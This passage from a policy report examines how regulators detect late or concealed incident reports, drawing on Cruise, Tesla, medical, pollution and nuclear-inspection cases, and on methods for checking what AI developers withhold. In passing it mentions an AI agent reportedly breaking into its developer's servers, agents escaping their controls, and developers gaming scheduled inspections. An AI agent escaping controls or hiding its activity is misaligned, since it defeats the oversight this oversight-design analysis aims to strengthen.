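The three fines total $2,112,500, or about $2,200 per car. Cruise had 950 cars and recalled all of them about a month after the crash, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. The same amount would have paid ten engineers about $211,000 each for one year.

Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, because it shut down the company's driverless taxi service in California. Fortune reported that the crash triggered a purge of Cruise's leadership, that the company laid off about a quarter of its workforce, and that GM cut back its plans for driverless cars. Cruise had also stopped its driverless operations across the country, although the DMV's order applied only in California. The official documents don't give a dollar value for the permits, but losing them must have cost Cruise many times as much as the fines.

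Concealment may not have caused all of these losses. If Cruise had described the dragging on 3 October, the DMV could still have suspended the permits because the car had failed to notice a person underneath it. Some executives might still have lost their jobs, and some customers might still have lost trust in the company. The case shows that suspension can cost a company far more than a fine, but not how much Cruise would have saved by being candid. A company that expects to lose its permit over the incident itself may even see concealment as its only chance of keeping the permit.

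### Extra reports as part of the settlement

NHTSA used the consent order to require periodic reports from Cruise, which had failed to report incidents truthfully. Every 90 days, the company had to report how many cars it ran and how many miles they drove in each zip code, its software updates, its known traffic violations, and the measures it used to judge safety. NHTSA could shorten the interval to 60 days and extend the order from two years to three. If Cruise missed a report, NHTSA could go directly to federal court to enforce the order.

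The mileage figures were especially useful for checking incident reports. Suppose two companies each report 20 crashes in a year, but one drives ten times as far as the other. The company with the higher mileage may be much safer, or it may be leaving crashes out. An official who saw only the crash counts would have no reason to check which. NHTSA does not routinely collect mileage under the Standing General Order, and in May 2026 it declined to start.

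### The inquiry into Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla was reporting crashes on time. *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (NHTSA, 2025) describes numerous reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. For most of these crashes, the order then in force required Tesla to report within one or five days of receiving notice. Tesla sent many of the late reports in a single batch. It blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

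NHTSA could spot these delays because each report gives the date of the crash. But the deadline runs from the date Tesla received notice, which NHTSA could not tell from the crash date. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter dated 25 September, NHTSA listed about 120 reports and demanded the date of notice for each. It also asked for a history of system failures and for the steps employees had taken to find crashes whose discovery Tesla attributed to an "Internal Data Process Review". NHTSA must rely heavily on Tesla's own records for the answers, as a regulator would if an AI developer disputed when it had discovered an incident.

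NHTSA was concerned about missing reports as well as late ones. In its September letter, it mentioned allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes that the company never reported, and asked for a list of any such crashes since August 2021. In a revised letter of 10 October, NHTSA dropped the demand for a list and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its vehicle data do not support, and whether it had finished searching its older data.

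The revised letter also asked Tesla why it had not reported a crash that killed four people, citing a newspaper article. According to the article's headline, Tesla had blamed a drunk driver. Under the order, however, a crash can be reportable no matter who caused it, if the system was engaged in the 30 seconds before. A question about a known crash is harder to evade than a request for all unknown ones, because officials can check the answer against police and court records.

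If each of 120 late reports counted as one violation, Tesla's maximum fine would grow by about $3.3 million a day and reach the $139.4 million cap after 42 days. Reports that were several months late would already have passed that point, after which further delay does not increase the fine. *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends* (Money Talks News, 2026) listed the inquiry as open in late April 2026, eight months after it began, and no penalty had become public by then. NHTSA had taken just under a year to settle with Cruise over two false reports about one crash.

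### The 2025 changes to the federal order

NHTSA issued the third version of the order on 24 April 2025, and it took effect on 16 June. The amended order still allows penalties for failures to report under earlier versions, so the change did not end Tesla's exposure to them.

| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious crashes | Report within one day | Report within five days |
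| Follow-up reports | Due at set intervals, even without news | Due only if there is new or different information |
| Months without a crash | Company files a report saying so | Company files nothing |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports the crash | One report is enough, unless another has materially different information |
| Minor damage involving an automated driving system | No damage threshold | Crashes below $1,000 excluded if another vehicle struck the automated one |

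Concealment is harder to detect now that companies without crashes no longer file monthly reports, because a company can hide a crash without lying or missing a deadline. NHTSA also loses a way to compare accounts when a carmaker and its software supplier no longer both report the same crash. Even the routine follow-up report provided some check. Cruise had eight more days to consider its second report and still left out the dragging, which made it harder to blame haste for the first omission.

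NHTSA defends the changes in its May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319, and says that reports of minor collisions seldom helped its investigations. This defence has some merit, because staff who read fewer trivial reports have more time for serious ones. But dropping the monthly statements must have saved little time for a company with nothing to report, and those statements helped NHTSA distinguish a company with no reportable crashes from one that had stopped reporting. Consumer Reports (2025), the product-testing organisation, criticised the revised order for doing too little about underreporting.

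Some commenters on the order wanted the reports to be independently verified. NHTSA refused, saying this would delay information and add to companies' costs. Instead, it reads police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to check whether companies are reporting, and it can investigate individual crashes.

The reporting order lasts three years from April 2025, so it will end in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it or completes its planned permanent regulation. Under a separate paperwork law, nobody has to answer a federal agency's standing request for information unless the request has a valid control number from the White House budget office. In March 2023, that office approved NHTSA's reporting scheme for three years. In a March 2026 notice, NHTSA called the scheme "currently approved", but in May the agency called it "previously approved" and asked for reinstatement. If the approval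 lapsed in between, a company could argue that it owed no reports during the gap.

### What carries over to general AI models

NHTSA's outside checks work because crashes happen on public roads. By the time Cruise called, the analyst at the Public Utilities Commission had already read about the San Francisco crash in the news. Cruise could leave out what its car did after stopping, but it could not hide the crash. If an agent breaks into its developer's own servers, as California alleges happened at OpenAI, the developer has a much better chance of hiding the whole event.

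Cars are also easier to track than general-purpose AI models. Each car has an identification number that appears in crash reports, so NHTSA could match a crash to one of Cruise's 950 vehicles. A general-purpose model has no comparable units, and thousands of customers may use it at once through products with other names. The developer holds most of the records of that use. An authority could ask for usage figures, much as NHTSA asked Cruise for mileage, but it would have fewer ways to check them.

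The largest difference is that developers of general-purpose models have no permit to lose. A legislature could create a permit, but an authority might hesitate to suspend it. Cruise's passengers could find another taxi, whereas a hospital that had built its records system on a model might be unable to replace it quickly. The DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver. A comparable measure for AI might stop a model from acting as an unsupervised agent but let people keep using it under supervision.

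Parts of the federal order would transfer more easily. A law could require a report whenever an AI agent had been operating in a system shortly before the system failed, whether or not the developer accepted that the agent was to blame. Many reports would concern failures that the agent did not cause, so the authority would need enough staff to sort them. The authority could also ask for the agent's activity logs along with the written account, since the video revealed what Cruise had left out of its account. Because a developer may have to report the same incident to both EU and California officials, those officials could compare reports if their confidentiality rules allowed it.

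## What do medicine, pollution control and nuclear inspection show about missing reports?

The Cruise and Tesla cases are too few to show how often companies fail to report, or what affects whether they report. Researchers have counted thousands of late and missing reports in medicine, and economists have run randomised experiments on pollution reporting. Nuclear inspectors have recorded what they could no longer establish after Iran removed their cameras.

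### Clinical trials with overdue results

US law requires sponsors of certain clinical trials, whether companies, universities or public bodies, to submit the results to a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. Results are due within a year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. Congress passed the law in 2007, but people disagreed about which trials it covered until a clarifying rule took effect in 2017. The first results under that rule were due in January 2018. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial.

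*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, *The Lancet*, 2020) applied the rule's criteria to all 316,342 trials in the registry. By 16 September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had submitted results for 1,722 of them on time (40.9%) and 964 late, and had submitted nothing for the other 1,523. The share submitted on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

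The authors found no public record of the FDA enforcing any part of the rule, and knew of no fines. They estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion, or over $1.6 million for each late or missing set of results. An FDA analyst told them in May 2018 that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance and focused on higher-risk trials and repeat offenders. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, more than three years after the first deadline.

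The earlier calculation of the penalty needed to secure a periodic report assumed that a missed deadline would almost certainly lead to a fine. The trial registry shows that this assumption can be very wrong. If a sponsor expects a 1% chance of a $1.6 million fine, its expected penalty is $16,000, which may be less than the cost of preparing the results.

Many sponsors may have been disorganised rather than secretive. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other sponsors outside industry and government. They were nearly 12 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. US government bodies did worst, reporting 31.4% of their trials on time. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, which could mean that some withheld results deliberately.

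DeVito and colleagues counted every trial they could identify as due, so sampling error is not a concern. They left out trials whose status was unclear and did not assess the quality of the results. They think compliance will improve only when regulators routinely impose fines. This is plausible, but their data cannot test it because the FDA had fined nobody, which left no group of fined sponsors to compare with the rest. The data do show that a clear deadline and a public record of who missed it were not enough to ensure compliance.

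Results missing from a clinical trial registry may still be available elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* follows 1,091 trials at seven universities that took their main measurements between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had posted summary results in the registry for only 46% of them, but had reported results somewhere, usually in a journal, for 81% within five years. The sample includes trials with no legal duty to post results, so these figures do not measure compliance. But they suggest that an authority should check what an AI developer has already published before treating a missing summary as concealment.

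DeVito and colleagues also built a public website, updated daily, that names each overdue trial and its sponsor. They could do this because sponsors register their trials before the results are due, which gives outsiders a list to check against. Outsiders could not build a similar site for AI developers' risk summaries in California, because the summaries are confidential and need not follow a common schedule.

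### Studies required after a drug's approval

The FDA can require a drug's maker to carry out further studies while the drug is on sale. The company must report its progress every year. If it misses the agreed dates without good cause, the FDA can fine it up to $250,000 per violation, and up to $10 million if the violations continue.

*The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) followed 614 studies that companies took on in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, the companies had completed just over half and had not started about a fifth. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), by the inspector general of the US health department, covered only drugs approved on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour. The drugs' makers still had to confirm that patients benefited. Of 278 such approvals,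 104 had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date.

In these cases the FDA knows that a study is late, but not what the study would have shown. A company that doubts its drug can therefore gain from delay, because it keeps selling the drug in the meantime. Some regulators deal with this by granting approvals that expire. The counts cannot show how many companies delayed on purpose, because studies may also run late when patients are reluctant to join a trial of a drug that their doctor can already prescribe. Both counts predate a December 2022 law that strengthened the FDA's powers over drugs approved on early evidence.

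### Reports of harm from medical devices

Device makers must normally report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction to the FDA within 30 days of learning about it. Nobody knows in advance which reports will be due, so they resemble an AI developer's incident reports more closely than trial results do. The FDA also depends heavily on the companies, which file more than 95% of the reports in its device database (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*).

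*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022, comparing the date the company said it learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, companies filed 71% of the reports on time and 13.5% late. The other 15.5% had a missing or invalid date, so nobody could tell whether they were late. Two-thirds of the late reports arrived after more than 180 days.

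| Event | Reports | Known to be late | Share known to be late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

The press release opens with the claim that manufacturers missed the deadline for more than 1.2 million reports. The total is that high only if the 685,094 reports without a valid date count as late. The researchers could establish lateness for about 600,000. The undated reports are still a problem, because no one can prove from a report without a date that the company missed the deadline. An authority could close this loophole by rejecting undated reports or by treating them as late until the company supplies a date.

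Among reports with valid dates, companies filed 22.4% late for the highest-risk class of devices and 6.9% late for the lowest. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of all late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). The FDA could therefore address more than half of the known late reporting by pursuing three companies. Everhart and colleagues recommended warning letters with follow-up enforcement. They argued that the deadline is feasible because most reports arrive on time. However, a company with a few simple products may find it much easier to meet than one with millions of devices in use.

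The study has a major limitation because it covers only reports that the FDA eventually received. A manufacturer that reported 900 injuries on time and hid another 100 would have a perfect record in this data, while one that reported all 1,000 but filed 100 of them late would look worse. The study also relies on the companies' own accounts of when they learned of injuries, much as NHTSA had to rely on Tesla's.

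Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. MedTech Dive cites an investigation by the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica that found the company had accumulated thousands of reports of problems before it notified the FDA. Everhart and colleagues could not determine whether late reports caused harm in the cases they studied, or why companies filed them late.

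In an editorial published with the study, other researchers called for the FDA to look for device failures in data from routine medical care instead of waiting for manufacturers to report them. Hospitals create those records for their own purposes, whether or not the manufacturer reports anything. An AI authority would need a comparable source, and the companies that use AI systems are the most likely to have one.

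### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants must have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and send the results to the state regulator. Before 2009, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator received the reports, but they were often false because an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different auditing system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one. Plants in the new system were randomly assigned auditors instead of choosing their own, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements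 soon afterwards, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. At least 52% of plants were therefore over the limit while their audit reports showed them within it. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Plants also reduced their pollution, mainly the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

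Because the researchers assigned the plants at random, the new system almost certainly caused the difference. But they changed several things at once, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of who paid the auditor from the effect of the repeated measurements. The two probably reinforced each other. An auditor paid from a central fund has less reason to please the plant but may still do careless work, and the repeated measurements gave each auditor a reason to be careful.

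The result is a good reason to distrust an AI developer's reports when the developer chooses and pays the person who checks them. It is less clear how an authority could copy the repeated measurements. An engineer can return to a chimney the next week and measure the same pollutant, but an auditor checking a developer's list of incidents has to find events that are missing from it. The authority could hide a few known incidents in the logs and see whether the auditor finds them.

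### Self-reports and inspections in Norway

*Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Regulations* (Telle, 2013) reports a field experiment in which Norway's environmental authorities randomly assigned firms either to be inspected or to audit themselves and report their own violations. Inspectors found more violations than the self-auditing firms reported. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have broken the rules about equally often, so the gap suggests that the self-auditing firms left violations out of their reports.

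This comparison is useful because it measures under-reporting without requiring proof that any particular firm lied. It cannot separate dishonesty from ignorance, since a trained inspector may notice a badly stored chemical that a manager has overlooked. The Norwegian firms may also have been more candid than firms elsewhere would be, because their regulator had real powers to inspect them.

An AI authority could use the same method. It might ask 40 companies that use AI agents to report a year's incidents, then randomly choose 20 of them and have its own staff go through the logs. If the staff found an average of six incidents per inspected company and the other 20 had reported an average of two, the authority could estimate that companies report about a third of the incidents an inspection would find. Nobody has yet measured that share for AI. Because there are only a handful of frontier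 developers, the authority would need to sample the companies that use their models, or weeks of each developer's logs, to have enough cases for the comparison.

### Air pollution on days without monitoring

Many American air-quality monitors have measured particle pollution only once every six days, on a schedule that the federal government publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite measurements and found that, between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution in the monitored areas was about 1.6% lower on monitoring days than on the days between them.

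A six-day cycle falls on every day of the week equally often, so differences between weekdays and weekends cannot explain the gap. Zou found that the gap was larger when pollution was high and a city risked exceeding the federal limit. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitoring days, which suggests that local officials helped coordinate the reductions. If so, public bodies as well as polluters were tempted to look good on those days, because a city that exceeds the limit faces stricter rules.

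An average of 1.6% is small, and the satellites measure haze through the whole atmosphere rather than the air people breathe. They also cannot identify which factories cut their emissions. But they pass over whether or not a ground monitor is running, so neither the cities nor the factories could influence when they measured. Without that independent record, the ground readings could all have been accurate and still made the air look cleaner over the year than it was.

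The same could happen to an AI authority that inspects on a published schedule. A developer could suspend its riskiest agents for the week of the inspection and restart them afterwards, without falsifying any records. Random inspection dates would make this harder. Continuous logs would help even more, if the inspector could examine a week that the developer had not chosen.

### The gap in the record of Iran's nuclear programme

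Iran has had a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, since 1974. The agreement requires Iran to account for its nuclear material and let inspectors check the account. A 2015 agreement with six world powers and the EU added more checks, including continuous monitoring of the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors aim for "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where material and equipment have been.

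The United States withdrew from the 2015 agreement in May 2018. Iran gave up its commitments in stages from May 2019 and stopped implementing them altogether on 23 February 2021. In June 2022, it decided to remove all the cameras and other monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the agreement.

Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, which the older safeguards agreement covered. The dates in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) show how uneven their knowledge had become by September 2025:

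| Subject | Most recent verification |
|---|---|
| Fordow enrichment plant | 10 June 2025 |
| Uranium stocks and fuel | 17 May 2025 |
| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 |
| Stocks of uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 |

Before June 2025, the IAEA knew that Iran had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges at its three enrichment plants, but not how many more it had made and stored elsewhere. The IAEA concluded that it would never be able to restore its knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production and stocks.

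An invented example shows why later access cannot solve this. Suppose a workshop held 1,000 rotors, the spinning part of a centrifuge, when the cameras stopped recording. Inspectors return four years later and count 1,500. The workshop may have made 500 and kept them all, or it may have made 5,000 and sent 4,500 to a site unknown to the inspectors. An accurate count fits both histories. Production records could help, but the government under inspection would have written them.

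Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined the attacks. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for safety reasons. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law that suspended cooperation. The IAEA then lost continuity of knowledge over the uranium as well. Its last estimate included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. According to an IAEA yardstick cited in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, that would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further.

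The IAEA has called for urgent action on the missing uranium but has not described the loss as permanent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg before the attacks, so they have a good starting figure. If they regain access, they can weigh and sample what remains and compare it with that figure. Even then, a shortfall of, say, 100 kg could mean that Iran had hidden the material or that the bombs had buried or dispersed it.

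Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The IAEA replied that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June, lists 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities as unaffected by the 2025 attacks. Inspectors had been able to visit only three of those 13, all at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Bomb damage therefore cannot explain the lack of access to the other ten. Iran's security argument is harder to dismiss, because the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

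Satellite images have supplied little of the missing information. The IAEA saw regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but it could not tell what the vehicles carried. Inspectors had also planned to visit an enrichment plant on 13 June 2025, the day after Iran declared it, but the bombing began that day. As of its confidential report of 13 November 2026, described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

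Diplomatic pressure has not restored access either. In September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The board had ruled Iran non-compliant over this failure 15 months earlier. Russia and China, Iran's allies, can veto any action by the Council. Inspectors visited Bushehr again in September, but no other site, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). Four Western governments were still pressing for access to the bombed sites on 19 November, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

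Iran is a single case, and a state at war differs from a company in almost every way that matters for enforcement. The bombing also makes it impossible to say how much the IAEA would know today if Iran had merely refused to cooperate. But the gap in the centrifuge record began in 2021, four years before the first attack, so the bombing did not cause it.

An AI authority could face both kinds of loss. If it regained access to a developer after a year without reports, it could test the model as it then stood, much as inspectors can weigh uranium. But it could not reconstruct what the model's agents had done that year unless someone had kept the logs. A developer should therefore have to keep logs even while it disputes its duty to report, preferably with a copy held by a third party. If the developer lost the dispute, the authority could then get the missing records.

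## How can outsiders find out what a silent developer is not reporting?

When a developer hides an incident, an authority has to look for evidence of it in other people's records. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the holders of information about a released model into four groups: hosts that run it, companies that build applications on it, users of those applications, and people the applications affect. The developer's employees can also report what they know, and researchers can test a public model without its developer's help.

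### Victims and complaints

A victim can notice an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July. But a victim often cannot tell that an AI system caused the harm. Stein and Dunlop give the example of recruiters who use GPT-4 to screen CVs and might reject people because of their names. Each applicant sees only one rejection, so finding the pattern would require comparing many applications. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that detecting such diffuse harms relies entirely on the people affected, whose accounts range from bug reports to police and news reports.

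California asks members of the public for the same details as developers when they report an incident, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A factory worker who was burned, for example, could give the date and describe the injury, but would have to guess whether the event met the state's definition of a reportable incident or involved the developer's internal use of the model.

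The EU has separate channels for complaints about AI systems and general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that anyone can use the Complaint Tool against providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The channel for general-purpose models is for businesses that build on them. A company attacked by an unreleased model may not be able to use either channel, but it can still write to the AI Office, which could use the information to question the developer.

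A complaint may not immediately lead to a formal demand. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses the rules with the developer. These talks can clear up a misunderstanding quickly, but a developer that has concealed an incident could also learn from them how little the Office knows.

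The Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can issue alerts that lead to an evaluation of a model. It first met only shortly before August 2026. Its members have no ongoing access to a developer's logs, so they are more likely to warn about what a model can do, which they can study from outside, than about an event the developer has concealed.

### Employees

An incident that never leaves the company will usually stay secret unless an employee reports it. Employees can also supply evidence that victims lack, such as a message showing the day engineers discovered the problem.

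SB 53 prohibits retaliation against a defined group of "covered employees" who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or internal compliance officers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel. The company must update the reporting employee monthly on its investigation and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). If the attorney general later obtained those summaries, they could help prove when the company's leaders learned of an incident.

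According to the bill's official digest, as reproduced by CalMatters, an employee can use the internal channel only if they believe in good faith that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The digest also states that an employee who wins a lawsuit over a violation of the protections can recover legal fees.

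The test works well for a missing incident report, because failing to file one violates the act, but less well for an event outside the state's narrow definition. To meet the test, an engineer who knew of another escape like the one that reached Hugging Face would need to believe that it revealed a catastrophic danger, or that the developer had broken some other part of the act, for instance by misleading the public about catastrophic risk. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) still credits the act with providing a secure channel and requiring employers to post employees' rights in the workplace.

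In Europe, anyone with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models can report to the AI Office anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, officials can then ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning the person's name, which helps because a first message may omit the date or the name of the model. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the Office should tell the person what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Since 2 August 2026, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had protection from retaliation under EU law. Before then, they relied mainly on confidentiality.

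An engineer in San Francisco could presumably use the European tool but might have little protection. EU law may not bind an American employer, and Digital Policy Alert does not list foreign authorities among the recipients of protected reports under SB 53. In Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, notes that American regulators also accept tips from abroad but have limited powers to protect the people who send them.

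From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised totals of employees' reports each year. A rise in the total could mean that there were more violations or that employees trusted the reporting channel more. Employees cannot report what nobody in the company has noticed, so their reports help little when a developer has avoided looking for incidents.

### Deployers and their logs

A deployer may hold the best outside evidence of what an AI agent did. In the invented factory accident, the plant would have the command that opened the valve, the sensor readings and the injury records. It might not have the text the model processed before it issued the command, because the model ran on the developer's servers. Sidhu and colleagues add that AI agents' memory systems may not record enough for investigators to trace an incident.

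Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep any system logs they control for at least six months, and to inform the provider and the market surveillance authority if they identify a serious incident. An authority could then learn of an incident even if the provider stayed silent. But the Omnibus postponed this part of the Act, so these duties will begin in December 2027 at the earliest. They also do not cover deployers of chatbots that are not high-risk.

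Combining logs from many deployers could reveal failures that no single deployer would recognise. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 tasks, and 500 companies each give it 2,000 tasks a month. The agent would make about 100 dangerous errors a month, but a typical company would see only one every five months and might dismiss it as a glitch. The developer may be the only party with data from enough companies to notice the pattern.

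Such a collection would raise privacy concerns, since logs can contain patients' records or private conversations. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI would limit political freedom. They point to a less intrusive precedent in Britain, where credit card companies continuously send anonymised payment data to the Office for National Statistics. A similar feed from AI companies could show which industries depend on a model. The feed would not include failures, but an authority could then ask hospitals or power companies about them directly.

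### Cloud companies, satellites and electricity

A cloud company that rents computers to a developer has records of how many machines the developer uses, when it uses them and what it pays. These records could show that a developer was still running a model it claimed to have shut down, or that its computing use had jumped without any new public product. They would not normally show what the model was doing. Stein and Dunlop found that competition and privacy concerns made cloud companies reluctant to share customer data, and that in 2024 governments generally lacked the power to demand it for routine monitoring.

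The cloud company may also have reasons to protect the developer. Amazon, for example, sells computing to AI developers and invests in Anthropic. Google runs its own models in its own data centres, so no separate host keeps a second set of records.

Satellite images can show a new data centre, its cooling equipment and its connection to the power grid. Electricity records can show roughly how heavily the centre is being used, if the utility or grid operator shares them. Neither can show whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running an agent that has escaped its controls. Nuclear inspectors faced the same limit with satellite images of Isfahan. Remote observation is more useful for checking a claim that a site has closed than for finding an unreported incident.

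### Public incident databases

Several organisations collect AI incidents from public sources. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on reputable news media. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions. An entry can appear within days of a news story. An authority that receives confidential reports could check each new entry against its files, and would have good reason to question the developer about any incident missing from them.

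The number of entries is a poor measure of how often AI systems fail, because journalists and volunteers do not sample incidents at random. Suppose chatbots and factory systems each cause 100 injuries in a year, and the press reports 40 of the chatbot injuries and two of the factory injuries. Chatbots would appear 20 times as dangerous. The same bias could make a famous developer look worse than an obscure one with the same safety record.

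Near misses are especially likely to be absent from public incident databases. Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the AI Incident Database contained more than 2,000 reports but was limited to tangible harms. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its current definition of an incident also includes events that nearly caused harm. But the wider definition does not help if only people who work for the developer know about a near miss.

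An authority could estimate how many incidents it is missing by comparing the complaints it has received with a database of incidents. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second. Suppose the database lists 60 incidents, the authority has complaints about 40, and 12 are on both lists. If the lists are independent, the total is about 60 × 40 / 12, or 200. The two lists together contain 88 different incidents, so about 112 remain unknown.

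The estimate would probably be too low, because serious accidents are more likely both to be covered by journalists and to prompt complaints. This would increase the overlap between the two lists and make them look more complete than they are. The method also cannot count incidents that had no chance of reaching either list, such as escapes inside a developer's own network.

### Testing a public model

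Researchers can check whether a company is serving the model it claims to serve by comparing its answers with those of a reference copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early version of this test for models whose weights are public. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two identical copies give different answers to the same question. The test therefore compares the whole pattern of answers, in four steps:

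1. Send the same set of prompts to the public service and to the reference copy, and collect several answers to each.
2. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same character or word fragment.
3. Calculate *D* = *A* + *B* − 2*C*, where *A* is the average number of matches between two reference answers, *B* the average between two answers from the service, and *C* the average between one of each.
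4. Estimate how large *D* becomes by chance when both sets of answers come from the same model, and flag the service if its *D* is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

Suppose reference answers match each other at 10 positions on average, answers from the service also match each other at 10, and mixed pairs, with one answer from each source, match at 8. Then *D* is 10 + 10 − (2 × 8), or 4. If the models were identical, mixed pairs would match as often as the others and *D* would be close to zero.

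Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against models they had altered by adding a watermark or by storing the weights less precisely, which saves money. The test could also detect a small amount of further training, even when the training data was unrelated to the test prompts.

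The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11. Each test cost less than $1. Chance cannot plausibly explain 11 flags, since a 1% false alarm rate would produce fewer than one on average among 31 services. But a flag does not prove deception, because a company may have made a mistake in its settings. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested. All of Together AI's services passed.

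### What newer tests have improved

Continuous testing for changes to a model has become much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests a single word fragment from a model and records the probabilities the model assigned to the likeliest choices. Hourly checks of a service at GPT-4.1 prices would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 services and found 37 suspected changes, but no provider confirmed any of them. Two of the providers they contacted did not reply, and two refused to share details.

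Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, disclosed these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It searches for prompts where two words are almost exactly tied to be the first word of the model's answer. With the randomness setting at its lowest, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI that it had redirected requests for one model to another, which is some evidence that the method finds real changes.

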